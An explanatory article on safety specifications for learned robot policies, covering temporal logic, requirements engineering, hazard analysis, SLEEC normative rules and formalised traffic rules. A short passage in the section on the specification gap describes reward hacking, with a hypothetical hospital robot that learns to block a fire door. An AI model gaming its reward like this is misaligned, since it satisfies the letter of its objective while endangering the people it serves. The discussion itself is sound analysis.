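# Specification gaps in learned robot behaviour: eliciting, formalising and checking safety requirements

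## What a safety specification is and how it can fall short

A safety specification describes what a robot must and must not do, precisely enough that anyone with a full record of a run can determine whether the robot complied. Engineers use specifications to test robots before release, to prove that a controller stays within set limits, and to halt a machine that strays outside them. The practice comes from software engineering, where two fields have worked on it for decades. Formal methods express required behaviour in logic and check programs against it, while requirements engineering studies how to find out what people need from a system. Both matter for robots because a robot can pass every check against its specification and still do harm that nobody thought to rule out.

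A *policy* is the function that maps what a robot senses, such as camera images and wheel readings, to its next motor commands. A *trace* is the record of states and actions from a run of the policy, such as an hour in a building. A *requirement* is a statement, usually in ordinary language, of what people need the robot to do or avoid. A *specification* is a set of requirements precise enough that a trace either satisfies or violates each one. An *environment assumption* is a statement about the world or other people that a specification or proof relies on, for example that the corridor floor is dry.

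A delivery robot might carry medicines along a hospital corridor under a single rule that is sensible and easy to check: always keep at least 0.5 m from people. If the robot finishes its round one night and parks across a fire exit, and nobody comes within several metres of it until morning, the whole trace satisfies the rule. The hospital's fire officer would still reject this behaviour because the robot is blocking an escape route.

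### Why a learned policy sharpens the problem

An engineer who programs a robot's parking behaviour by hand has to choose where it parks, and a colleague who reads the code can ask whether the robot will block the exit. A learned policy cannot be checked this way, because training on demonstrations or a reward signal sets the numerical weights of a neural network, and no weight corresponds to a decision about parking. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) lists this lack of interpretability among the main obstacles to trusting learned policies, along with poor performance in situations unlike the training data.

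A reward function scores behaviour without marking the point at which it becomes unacceptable, and a set of demonstrations doesn't state which of its features matter. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, a roadmap paper from a British research programme on autonomous systems, observe that for some systems the task requirement is only to match observed human behaviour, as when developers ask whether a program that reads X-rays agrees with an expert. In such cases the specification is the only explicit statement of the limits, and anything its writers left out appears nowhere else in a form that anyone can inspect.

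A policy does not learn unstated limits by chance. A case study in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) had three pre-trained robot models search a house for an object, under a rule that the robot had to visit three regions within 180 time steps and stay out of two others. Without modification, the models broke the rule in every episode. They had not been given the rule, and a robot heading straight for the object was unlikely to visit all three regions. Even so, the result is a fair indication of how little task training alone does to meet unstated requirements.

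An evaluator also can't infer much about the rest of a robot's behaviour from its success at the task. *SPECOLA* (2026), which presents a tool for evaluating robots against specifications, cites a criticism by the roboticist Hadas Kress-Gazit and others that success rates reveal little about how well a robot did the job or how it failed. It also cites SafeVLA-Bench, a benchmark whose developers measured a gap between task success and safety on two standard suites of simulated tasks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to components. A robot may misbehave even if a model inside it has strong benchmark results, and even a proven property of the model is of practical use only once someone has connected it to what the whole system has to do.

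### Writing a rule in temporal logic

Many robot specifications use a temporal logic, a logic with operators for time. The basic one is linear temporal logic (LTL), which treats a run as a sequence of discrete steps. At each step, basic statements called predicates, such as "the robot is moving" or "the alarm is sounding", are either true or false. The usual connectives ("and", "or", "not", "implies") combine predicates into longer statements, and four operators specify when statements must be true.

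- *Always*, written G: "G not collision" means that the robot never collides with anything.
- *Eventually*, written F: "F at_ward" means that sooner or later the robot reaches the ward.
- *Next*, written X: "G (alarm implies X halted)" means that whenever the alarm sounds, the robot is at a standstill one step later.
- *Until*, written U: "(not moving) U hatch_closed" means that the robot stays where it is until someone closes its hatch.

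Some texts write a box for G and a diamond for F. Formulas of this kind stay readable at realistic length. One safety rule in *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, requires that a jar stay on its support until it is closed, never be dropped, and stay upright throughout. Under the standard definition of "until", which Manganaris and colleagues give in their survey, the second condition must become true at some point. A robot that never touches the jar therefore violates the rule because the jar never gets closed, even though the robot has done nothing dangerous.

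That catch reflects an old distinction in computer science between *safety*, the property that nothing bad ever happens, and *liveness*, the property that something good eventually happens. In *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) note that industry uses "safety" more broadly, for strict deadlines and stable operation as well as for limits that a machine must never cross. A robot that stays in its charging bay satisfies many pure "never" rules, so specifications commonly pair them with a goal, such as reaching a target while avoiding every obstacle.

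For the corridor rule LTL is too coarse, since the rule concerns a measured distance. Signal temporal logic (STL) builds predicates from measurements and thresholds, and attaches a time interval to each temporal operator. With d for the distance in metres from the robot to the nearest person, the rule becomes

G[0,∞) (d ≥ 0.5)

or, in words, "at every moment from now on, d is at least 0.5". Sogokon and colleagues use a formula of exactly this form for a vehicle that has to keep a minimum distance from an obstacle. A delivery deadline would take the other operator: F[0,600] (w ≤ 1), with w for the distance to the ward door, means that the robot comes within a metre of the door in the next 600 seconds. STL also assigns each trace a number, its robustness, for how far the trace clears the rule or falls short of it.

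Even with the deadline added, neither formula requires the robot to keep the exit clear, so a robot that delivers its medicines in nine minutes and then parks across the fire door satisfies both.

### Acceptable, permitted and actual behaviour

Let A be the set of traces that the people concerned (here patients, visitors, ward staff and the fire officer) would accept. Let L be the set of traces that satisfy the specification, and P the set of traces that the policy produces across the conditions in which it will operate. Any check is meant to show that P lies inside L, but people want P to lie inside A.

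Some of these sets are better known than others. A formula defines L exactly, and a computer can decide whether a given trace belongs to it. Engineers observe P one run at a time or reason about it through a mathematical model. P depends on the building and the people in it as much as on the policy. No one has a list of the traces in A. People can look at a trace and object to it, though they may well disagree with each other, and they may not think of an objection in advance. The fire officer, for example, may never have thought about parked robots until she saw one.

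The *specification gap* is L minus A, the set of traces that satisfy the specification but that the people concerned would reject. Examples are the robot across the fire exit, a robot that follows a frightened visitor down the corridor for ten minutes at a distance of 0.6 m, and a robot that stays in place a metre in front of a team rushing to a cardiac arrest.

*Over-restriction* is A minus L, the acceptable behaviour that the specification rules out. A nurse who takes a parcel from the robot's tray comes well within 0.5 m of it, so the rule as written prevents the robot from ever handing anything to anyone. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a similar problem for an automated car in a market square crowded with people crossing the road. The safest course is to wait until the way ahead is completely clear, but that may take a very long time, while a driver who creeps forward gets through.

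A *conformance failure* is a trace in P minus L, in which the policy breaks a rule that the specification contains. For example, the corridor robot rounds a corner and passes a visitor at 0.3 m. Checks are meant to find this kind of failure, but not every conformance failure is unwelcome. If the policy lets the nurse take her parcel, that run also breaks the rule, and a simple count of violations gives it the same weight as the near miss at the corner.

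Suppose a check succeeds completely, so that P lies inside L. Any trace that the policy produces and people reject is then one the specification permits. It is in L but not in A, which places it in the specification gap. There may be no such traces, since a policy can satisfy a loose specification without ever entering the gap, but the check cannot establish whether any exist.

Adding a rule can remove traces from L but never adds any, so the gap can only shrink or stay the same, while over-restriction can only grow or stay the same. Suppose the hospital adds that the robot must never stop within 2 m of a fire exit. This removes the night-time parking from L, but also the run in which a patient falls in front of the robot beside the exit and the robot rightly stops. The new rule may even conflict with the distance rule there, if the robot can keep its distance from the patient only by standing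 still. A specification that no trace satisfies has no gap, but no robot can meet it. A good specification keeps both the gap and over-restriction small, and its length is a poor guide to whether it does.

Even a small gap in a specification can matter a lot, because training can steer a robot towards behaviour that the specification fails to rule out. Manganaris and colleagues list reward hacking, in which a policy collects reward by means its designers did not intend, among the known failures of reinforcement learning. For example, a hypothetical hospital robot penalised during training for being close to people would learn to wait in quiet places. In many hospitals, the quietest spot in a corridor is the recess in front of a fire door, so the robot could end up blocking the door because of its training rather than by chance.

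### Assumptions about the world

The corridor rule is about the true distance between a robot and a person. The robot has no direct access to that distance, only a scanner, wheels and brakes. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software researchers, gave the standard account of this divide between the environment and the machine in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). As Zave sums up the paper, only the environment matters for requirements. Jackson uses the same framework in a companion article, *The meaning of requirements* (1997).

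Jackson separates the machine that engineers build from the environment in which they install it. A requirement R is a condition on the environment that the customer wishes to make true. An environment assertion E describes what is true there anyway, whatever the machine does. A specification S, in his strict sense, mentions only events and states that the machine and the environment share, such as sensor signals and motor switches. The three have to stand in the relation

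E, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows by logic from E and S together, with no further knowledge of the world.

His example is a lift. The sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor is off. Software that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If brake wear lets the car coast for 12 inches, it stops 3.75 inches too high and a passenger trips. The software still meets its specification, and the specification was right for the lift that the engineers described, but their statement that the car rises 8 inches after the motor is off is no longer true.

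By this standard the corridor rule is a requirement but not a specification for the machine, because people can also change the distance by walking up to the robot. A specification in Jackson's sense might be that the robot brakes whenever the scanner reports an object within 0.8 m. Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s and stops within 0.3 m. The distance then stays at 0.5 m or more, provided the scanner detects every person and people stand still. But if stopping takes half a second and a visitor walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, she covers the remaining 0.5 m by the time it halts, and the two touch even though the robot met its specification.

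How an evaluator classifies that run depends on what the trace records. If the trace contains only scanner readings and brake commands, it satisfies the braking rule but people reject it, so it belongs to the specification gap. If ceiling cameras add true distances and the evaluator tests the 0.5 m rule itself, the same run is a conformance failure. Recording more in the trace therefore closes some gaps, but not all. For example, the hospital might require that the robot never hold up an evacuation, and specify that it halt as soon as the alarm sounds. This rule meets the requirement if people can get past a stationary robot anywhere on its route. If the robot halts in a narrow doorway, people cannot get past, but the halt still satisfies the rule, whatever else the trace records.

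Jackson also asks that every basic term have a *designation*, an informal rule for recognising the thing it stands for. For the corridor rule, designations would settle whether "person" includes a patient under a blanket on a trolley, and where on the robot the half metre begins. He traces part of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to a missing designation. Operators read an indicator as "valve shut", but it showed only whether current was reaching the magnet that moved the valve.

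Learning adds assumptions that nobody listed. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) apply Zave and Jackson's relation to machine learning, where a system's behaviour depends on what its training data contained. Their test case is a simulated car that detects pedestrians with a learned model and brakes by a fixed rule. They varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing, and searched for combinations in which the car failed to brake properly. They found failures with children, who appear small, with people who crossed from left to right, and in bad weather. The system relied on something close to the assumption that pedestrians cross from the right, which no engineer would have written down.

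Bennaceur and colleagues set aside failures outside the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers declare it fit to operate. For other failures, they suggest that engineers can change the system, state the requirement more exactly, or narrow the assumptions, for example by excluding extreme fog. Narrowing the assumptions immediately makes the reasoning valid again, but it protects pedestrians only if something keeps the car off the road in such fog. They acknowledge that the search covers only the factors that somebody thought to vary.

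Formal proof similarly depends on how accurately the system is described. Sogokon and colleagues discuss a project in which researchers formalised three passages from the rules of the air and checked a model of an unmanned aircraft against them. If the model does not represent the aircraft faithfully, the result does not apply to the aircraft. Such a proof shows that the traces of the modelled policy lie inside L, but some traces of the real policy may still fall outside it.

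### Useful and damaging incompleteness

Every specification leaves something out. The corridor rule has no term for the robot's colour, the medicines in its tray or the day of the week, and leaving these out is useful because every extra detail makes a formula harder to read and a proof harder to complete. Abeywickrama and colleagues distinguish incompleteness that comes from abstraction from incompleteness that defeats the purpose of the specification. The same omission can be of either kind, depending on the specification's purpose. A formula without fire exits is a sound abstraction if the hospital wants to know whether the robot keeps its distance from people, but it is missing something essential if the hospital wants to know whether the robot is safe to leave running overnight.

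How much incompleteness is tolerable also depends on the specification's purpose. Leaving things out helps someone who is sketching a specification to explore a design, since a rough version takes little effort and exposes ambiguities early. But when the goal is to prove a property, missing knowledge can lead to a false alarm or a false assurance. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite the verification of an infusion pump, a device that feeds drugs into a patient's bloodstream, in which an incomplete specification produced a false alarm. The engineers eliminated the false alarm, but the resulting specification was, in their words, "much more complex".

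Their other example comes from synthesis, in which a program constructs a controller directly from a specification. Engineers specified that a warehouse robot must never hit a wall. With no assumptions about the environment, the program had to allow for walls that move and strike the robot, so it reported that no controller could meet the specification. The outcome changed once the engineers added that walls stay where they are, which a human worker would not have needed to be told. The corridor rule has the same defect. People move, so no controller can guarantee the 0.5 m until someone states how fast they walk and whether they might approach a robot that has already stopped.

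Abeywickrama and colleagues mention the partial model as one remedy. Engineers mark the parts of a description that they know to be incomplete, so that an analysis can take the marks into account. This suits omissions that the writers are aware of. The moving walls were discovered because the synthesis program returned no controller, and the pump's false alarm because somebody investigated it. A missing rule about fire exits produces no error. The robot parks, the log shows full compliance, and the omission remains until someone who knows the building thinks of it or sees where the robot has stopped.

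## Deriving requirements from hazard analysis and from the people affected

Hazard analysis helps people anticipate dangers and plan for them before a robot is deployed. Analysts describe the task step by step, ask how each step could go wrong and what harm would follow, and write a requirement wherever the design does too little to prevent that harm. These methods are older than learned robots but still apply to them, because the analysis starts from what the robot does and what happens to the people near it. Analysts can discuss both without knowing how a policy works inside.

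### Guide words

One such method is SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), which adapts HAZOP, a team brainstorming technique from the 1960s, to computer systems. Analysts apply each of five guide words to every step of the task. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) defines the words for robots roughly as follows.

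- *Omission*: the robot does not act when it should.
- *Commission*: the robot acts without a valid trigger.
- *Early*: the robot acts too soon, either by the clock or relative to some other event.
- *Late*: the robot acts too late, in either sense.
- *Value*: the robot acts on wrong data, or with the wrong movement or force.

For each plausible deviation, the analysts record its possible causes, its effects, any protection the design already has, and a recommendation. Suppose a team does this for the hospital delivery robot at the step "park for the night". Under "value", they would consider a robot that parks in the wrong place, and someone would have to say which places are wrong. If the fire officer is in the room, she will probably mention the exit. But the team can apply "value" to parking only if its task description includes that step, rather than ending when the medicines reach the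 ward.

Analysts can also apply guide words to conditions. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, considers a robot that helps patients to stand up and should start only when its battery has enough charge. Applying "no" and "other than" to that condition reveals that the robot could unbalance a patient and make them fall. If the battery is charged but the robot registers it as low, the robot does not start and the patient is only confused. The analysts also list the hypotheses they made, so that domain experts can confirm or reject them. This gives a team a chance to catch a false environment assumption while it is still easy to correct.

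Stefanakos and colleagues point out that the results of the analysis depend on the analysts' imagination and on whether the finished robot matches the design they analysed. That match is harder to maintain for a learned policy, because further training can change what the robot does at any step without any change to the design document.

### The dressing robot

Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, analysed a two-armed robot that helps a person into a jacket or surgical gown. They drew the task as a flow chart, in which the robot asks for consent, finds the garment, grasps it and brings it to the person. They applied the five guide words at about 20 points on the chart and graded each result from "annoyance", where the user waits or gets distracted, through discomfort and bruising to serious injuries such as sprains. Because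 the robot could wrongly confirm that it has found the garment, one resulting requirement is that it check twice before it starts, using several sensors and a question to the user.

They analysed mistakes by the user with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed for accidents in which every component works as designed. Analysts draw the system as controllers, including any person who gives commands, that issue actions and receive feedback. For each action, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller omits it, issues it when it should not, issues it too early, too late or out of order, or continues it for the wrong length of time. Any case that could lead to harm is an *unsafe control action*. The analysts look for its causes, such as missing feedback or a user's wrong idea of what the robot is doing, and write a constraint to prevent it.

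One hazard from this part of the analysis is "user obstructs path". The robot is about to move its arm, the user moves into the way because of a distraction or an unclear instruction, and the two collide. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original recommendation listed three measures joined by "and/or": tracking where the user is, a boundary at which the robot warns them, and an emergency stop. Read literally, this wording allows a robot to sound an alert and keep moving. Chakraborty and colleagues split the recommendation into separate requirements when they translated the dressing requirements into a formal language.

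Delgado Bellamy and colleagues note that safety standards often recommend an emergency stop, but that a sudden stop can hurt someone whom the robot is dressing or helping to balance. If the user stumbles with one arm in a sleeve and the robot freezes, the run satisfies a requirement to stop when there is a risk of collision, but she may still fall. The requirement meant to protect her therefore puts this run in the specification gap. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) describes a dressing robot built from a SHARD and STPA analysis, with a more careful fallback. If a snag or discomfort persists, the robot must abort the task safely and offer the user options for further help.

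### A robot that holds patients still

Stefanakos and colleagues (2026) analysed MammoBot, a prototype two-armed robot that supports patients with little upper-body strength during a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold the patient because of the radiation. The team worked out the procedure with radiographers, radiologists and roboticists, and met representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association, a British charity. At that meeting they learned about the physical and psychological difficulties of positioning, so they added comfort checks and points at which the patient can speak up.

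This work produced an eight-phase procedure and 19 requirements. The team then used SHARD to look for technical and procedural deviations, and STPA to look for unsafe actions by the radiographer or the patient. For example, a radiographer might accept the patient's posture before it is stable, or a patient might move away before the arms have returned to rest. Many of the hazards came from bad timing or a misread display, with no component at fault.

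The effect on the requirements is clearest in the first one listed, which obliged the robot to respond to the radiographer's commands in under a second. A robot that instantly obeyed a premature command would have met it. In the revised version, the robot carries out a command only after start-up is complete, the posture is valid and the patient is ready, and the one-second limit applies from then on. The team also wrote seven new requirements, under which the robot must wait for a stabilisation period after any change of posture and check the posture again after an interruption.

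MammoBot computes a path for its arms, and an operator approves it before the arms move. A learned policy that produces motor commands one at a time has no path to approve, so a similar requirement would have to limit something else, such as where the arms may go or how hard they may press. Learned policies also make STPA's search for causes harder, because nobody can read the reason for an action from a network's weights, but analysts can still ask what harm the action would do.

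### How much an analysis finds

Delgado Bellamy and colleagues report finding 105 hazards from robot errors with SHARD and 41 from user errors with STPA. Each method was applied to a different kind of error, so the counts do not show that SHARD finds more hazards. In a fair comparison, separate teams would each use one method to analyse the same robot with the same scope. The overlap between their lists could also be used to estimate how many hazards both teams missed.

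One researcher identified the hazards and another then assessed the methods' shortcomings, which gives some evidence of what the analysis missed. The analysis considered that a relative might distract the user, but it left out injuries to relatives or pets who come within the robot's reach. It might also not fully cover the timing of joint actions, and it included little on long-term effects, such as a user becoming dependent because the robot helps too often. The paper proposes adding the guide word "periodically" to prompt analysts to think about repetition. An engineer working alone would not know how much help is too much, so the paper also recommends that healthcare experts assess such cases.

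The task description also led to omissions because the flow chart assumed that the user would follow the expected dressing sequence. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* reports the same weakness in its underlying hazard analysis, which used simplified scenarios. The project team therefore watched people dress other people and refined the requirements from those trials. Such trials can reveal steps and movements missing from a flow chart, but only those that occur with the participants.

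### Rules from lawyers, carers and users

The severity scale in the dressing analysis measures mainly physical injury. Undressing someone in front of an open window would rank near the bottom because it injures nobody, although many people would mind it more than a bruise. To capture such objections, researchers in York and Toronto ask ethicists, lawyers, psychologists, carers and others to write *SLEEC rules*, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express.

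Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, show how such a rule is derived. They begin with a principle from social care, that services should ensure users' privacy and autonomy. The corresponding rule for an assistive robot is that it should open the curtains when the user tells it to, unless the user is undressed. Whoever writes the rule needs to know what the robot can do and detect, which here includes taking requests, recognising whether someone is undressed, and opening curtains. If the robot could not recognise visitors, nobody could write a usable rule about them, and the specification would not cover that part of the user's privacy.

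In the SLEEC notation, a short version of the rule reads

when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed

Names with a capital letter refer to events, which happen at an instant, and lower-case names refer to measures, which the robot can read at any time. The "unless" part is called a *defeater* because it cancels the duty. Writers can add "otherwise" to give a fallback for a missed deadline.

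Different people's rules can conflict. Another rule for the dressing robot requires it to start dressing the user within ten minutes of a request, unless the curtains are open. The exception protects privacy, but a claustrophobic user may want the curtains open while she dresses. The robot then has no deadline, so she could wait all morning without the robot breaking the rule.

### Checking rules against a named concern

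Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, developed N-Check, a method that finds faults in a set of SLEEC rules. It turns each question about the rules into a satisfiability query, a logical formula for which a program called a solver either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. Stakeholders describe behaviour they do not want as a *concern*. Let L(R) be the set of traces that obey every rule in the set R, and L(c) the set of traces in which the concern c occurs. The rules are *insufficient* for c if

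L(R) ∩ L(c) ≠ ∅

or, in words, if at least one trace contains the unwanted behaviour and obeys every rule.

Take the curtain rule on its own, and the concern that the robot opens the curtains on request while the user is undressed:

exists OpenCurtainRequest and underDressed while OpenCurtain within 30 minutes

N-Check first removes the "unless" by moving its condition to the front, so that the rule applies when there is a request and the user is *not* undressed. It then translates the rule and the concern into logic, with times in minutes:

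- Rule: for every request at a time t, if the user is not undressed at t, the curtains open at some time between t and t + 30.
- Concern: there is a request at some time t, the user is undressed at t, and the curtains open at some time between t and t + 30.

The solver can make both true with a trace in which the user asks at minute 0 while undressed and the robot opens the curtains at minute 1. The trace obeys the rule because the rule required nothing of the robot if the user was undressed when she asked. The defeater cancelled the duty to open the curtains but did not forbid the robot to open them. The ordinary English sentence contained that prohibition, but the short version left it out.

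The writers can repair the rule by ending it with "unless underDressed then not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes", after which the same query has no solution. However, the rule still depends only on how the user is dressed when she makes the request. If she asks while dressed and starts to undress ten minutes later, the robot could open the curtains at minute 20 and still comply. The solver will find this trace if someone queries the broader concern, "exists OpenCurtain and underDressed", but the earlier query could not have revealed it.

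Another rule might forbid the robot to open the curtains while the user is undressed. If she undresses straight after asking for them to be opened and stays undressed for half an hour, the robot is both required and forbidden to open them. In N-Check's terminology, this is a *situational conflict*, and N-Check can also search for many such conflicts.

It also has a test for over-restriction, which checks whether the rules still allow something the stakeholders want the robot to be able to do. In one example, the robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. It therefore has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it can't stay for the half hour the stakeholders wanted. The test reports a problem only if the rules exclude every way of achieving the purpose, so rules can pass even if they exclude most of the acceptable ways.

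### What the checks found in practice

Feng, Townsend and colleagues tried the method on nine systems, among them the dressing robot, a drone that treats tree diseases and a system that monitors drivers' attention. Eight stakeholders, including a lawyer, an ethicist and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand before the tool analysed them. The results by type were as follows.

| Type of issue | What it means | Confirmed issues |
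|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering the rule always leads to a violation | 0 |
| Situational conflict | Triggering the rule leads to a violation in some circumstances | 20 |
| Redundancy | The other rules already imply this one | 8 |
| Over-restriction | The rules prevent the system from achieving a stated purpose | 2 |
| Insufficiency | The rules permit a named concern | 38 |

These add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62. The stakeholders dismissed a further six concerns as spurious, and subtracting those may explain the difference. A later paper on the same tool reports 40 issues for the same 233 rules, so the totals are less certain than the general pattern.

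The stakeholders missed the 20 conflicts even though they had discussed and agreed the rules, which shows that human review can overlook such problems. Each conflict involved only two or three rules and arose only in narrow circumstances. Insufficiency was the most common problem and occurred in all nine systems. Across all the issues, 60% of changes added a rule and 23% refined an existing one. The evidence is limited because the trial had no control group and the stakeholders were co-authors of the paper, although they were separate from the group that built the tool.

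Naming a concern also takes judgement. For the dressing robot, three of the four concerns the tool raised were spurious. In one discussion, the stakeholders had to decide whether it was bad that patients could disconnect the sensors that monitor their health. If a concern is too broad, L(c) includes behaviour that people accept, and a trace the solver finds may lie outside the specification gap.

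*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version of the software that runs these checks. Alongside the trace, it lists the existing rules that mention the events in the concern. In a trial with a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer, all four resolved issues faster than with the old version, partly because the editor also autocompleted what they typed. The list helped when it contained three rules, but with nine it was little better than reading the whole set. Stakeholders still had to decide what the missing rule should be.

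The solver considers every trace that the rules allow, but it checks only the concerns that someone has written down. For the hospital robot, it could prove the rules sufficient for a hundred concerns about collisions and privacy without checking anything about the fire exit. If the rules' vocabulary has no event or measure for the exit, nobody can write the concern until they add one. A hazard analysis can supply more concerns. Each of the 146 hazards from the dressing study could become a query, as far as the notation can express it. The checks would still miss whatever the analysts left out, including the pets and the long-term dependence.

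### Language models as assistants

Feng, Marsso and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify how a robot's capabilities relate to each other, a narrower task than finding hazards that people overlook. N-Check treats every event and measure as unrelated to the others, but stakeholders rely on connections that seem too obvious to mention. Suppose one rule has the robot mute its notifications when the battery is low, and another has it send the user a warning. A person sees at once that the rules clash, but the solver has no information connecting muting with warning. GPT-4 correctly suggested that the two contradict each other, and with that relation added, the solver can detect the conflict.

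This makes the analysis of existing rules more accurate, but naming a new hazard is a different task, so success here is no evidence that a model would have identified the fire exit. A direct test would have a model and a team of analysts list hazards for the same robot, then have independent experts judge those that only the model listed.

The relations also act as environment assumptions. Each one rules out traces as impossible, so a false one can rule out a trace that does happen. The method allows a relation in which a measure makes an event impossible, so a model might propose, as common sense, that curtains do not open while someone is undressed. This confuses what should happen with what can. The solver would then discard the trace that exposed the fault in the curtain rule and report the rule as sufficient. Feng, Marsso and colleagues filter the suggestions for logical inconsistencies,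 but this one might not contradict any of the others. The stakeholders who review the list afterwards would then have to notice the error.

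## Taking requirements from traffic rules and safety standards

In a hazard analysis, analysts work out the requirements from a description of the task. For some robots, much of that work seems to have been done already. Self-driving cars share the road with people who follow a traffic code, and factory robots have to meet safety standards that committees have revised over several editions. Sogokon and colleagues describe such regulations as an immediate source of specifications for a machine that takes over from a human operator.

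Codes of practice appeal to engineers because anyone can look them up and a government or committee has already settled many of the disagreements stakeholders would otherwise bring to a workshop. When driverless taxis in Texas passed school buses that had stopped for children, nobody had to debate whether the taxis should have waited. Authorities can also enforce these codes. In Great Britain, drivers commit an offence if they break a Highway Code rule worded with "MUST" or "MUST NOT". According to The Highway Code's *Introduction*, breaking a rule worded with terms such as "should" is not an offence in itself, but courts may use it as evidence of liability.

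However, the writers of these codes had human readers in mind. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that driving instructors spend much of their time on special cases, and that much of the driving test checks whether learners interpret the rules the same way. An engineer who formalises only the text therefore leaves out what people learn in lessons.

### What the Highway Code leaves to the driver

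Under Rule 163, in The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, a driver who has overtaken a vehicle should return to the left promptly but "not cut in". The rule limits both how late and how early the driver should return, without a number for either. Suppose an engineer decides that the car must return within 10 seconds of drawing clear, and only once it is 30 m ahead. A car travelling 2 m/s faster than the other vehicle needs 15 seconds to get 30 m ahead, so it cannot meet both conditions. A human driver would wait a little longer or accept a smaller gap, depending on the traffic behind, the weather and whether the other vehicle is a lorry or a bicycle.

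Other parts of the rule are easier to formalise. As a guide, drivers should leave at least 1.5 m when they overtake a cyclist at up to 30 mph. This minimum translates almost directly into signal temporal logic, but above 30 mph the rule specifies only "more space".

Rule 167 is harder to check. Drivers should not overtake when they would force another road user to swerve or slow down. A trace can show that the other car slowed down, but not that the overtaking car forced it to. Under Rule 168, a driver being overtaken should slow down if necessary to let the other driver pass, so the same deceleration may reflect either courtesy or danger. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to estimate what the other driver would have done if nobody had overtaken, which requires an environment assumption about that driver's intentions.

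An engineer could avoid the question of cause by forbidding the car to affect anyone else. To change lanes, the car would then have to wait for a gap large enough for everyone else to continue undisturbed. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, consider this rule and reject it as over-cautious because such a car would block traffic.

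Exceptions are also easy to lose when engineers formalise one rule at a time. Rule 165 forbids overtaking across double white lines if the line nearest the driver is solid, but refers to Rule 129 for exceptions. The introduction to The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* qualifies every rule about priority: "Always give way if it can help to avoid an incident." A car that takes its priority at a junction might satisfy a formula for that junction and still not follow this advice.

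### A motorway rule in temporal logic

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) formalised rules for German motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They argue that traffic law is imprecise partly because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence. An automated car records its surroundings, so an evaluator can apply a much more exact rule.

They began with the German road traffic regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They restated each rule in more precise ordinary language so lawyers could check it, then defined its predicates and wrote the formula. They used metric temporal logic, which adds time intervals to the operators of LTL, and included operators that refer to the past.

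One rule requires a car to keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead of it in its lane. If another vehicle cuts in, the car has three seconds to restore the distance. With shortened names, the formula is

G ((same_lane and in_front and not O[0,3] cut_in_starts) implies safe_distance)

The operator O means "once", so O[0,3] cut_in_starts is true if a cut-in started in the last three seconds. The predicates have the following definitions.

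- *same_lane*: the two vehicles occupy at least one lane in common.
- *in_front*: the other vehicle's rear bumper is ahead of the car's front bumper.
- *cut_in_starts*: the other vehicle is cutting in now but was not doing so a moment earlier. A vehicle is cutting in if it occupies more than one lane, including the car's lane, and is heading towards that lane from the side.
- *safe_distance*: the gap is larger than the distance the car needs to stop, including its reaction time, minus the distance in which the vehicle ahead can stop.

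For the last predicate, Maierhofer and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 0.3 s, braking of 10 m/s² for the car and 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle ahead. With speeds v for the car and u for the vehicle ahead, the required gap in metres is

v²/20 − u²/21 + 0.3v

If both drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), this comes to 11.1 m. The two-second gap in Rule 168 of the Highway Code would be 60 m at that speed. The formula makes the legal phrase exact, but the distance it gives depends on the parameters, and these values suit a car with very fast reactions and excellent brakes on a dry road.

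The definition of a cut-in includes no distance condition, so a lorry that changes lanes 150 m ahead also counts. This does little harm in this rule, because it gives the following car three seconds of leeway. But Maierhofer and colleagues designed their predicates for reuse, and an engineer who used this one to express "do not cut in" would forbid the car to change lanes in front of anyone. This is a problem of designation in Jackson's sense, because the predicate's definition is broader than its name implies.

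The three seconds of leeway also create a specification gap. The rule does not limit the distance during that time, so a car may speed up to intimidate the driver who has just pulled in, as long as it drops back before the time runs out. The paper presents nine rules from a longer list, and these leave a more serious gap. None of them limits how closely the car may pull in ahead of another vehicle, so it could cut in on every vehicle it overtakes and still satisfy all nine.

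A project described in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) dealt with vague terms differently. Working with a vehicle manufacturer and a law firm, the team formalised 111 German rules relevant to motorway driving, writing one version of each to detect clear compliance and another to detect clear violations. Traces that match neither version are left for a person to judge, whereas a single threshold would classify them automatically and perhaps wrongly.

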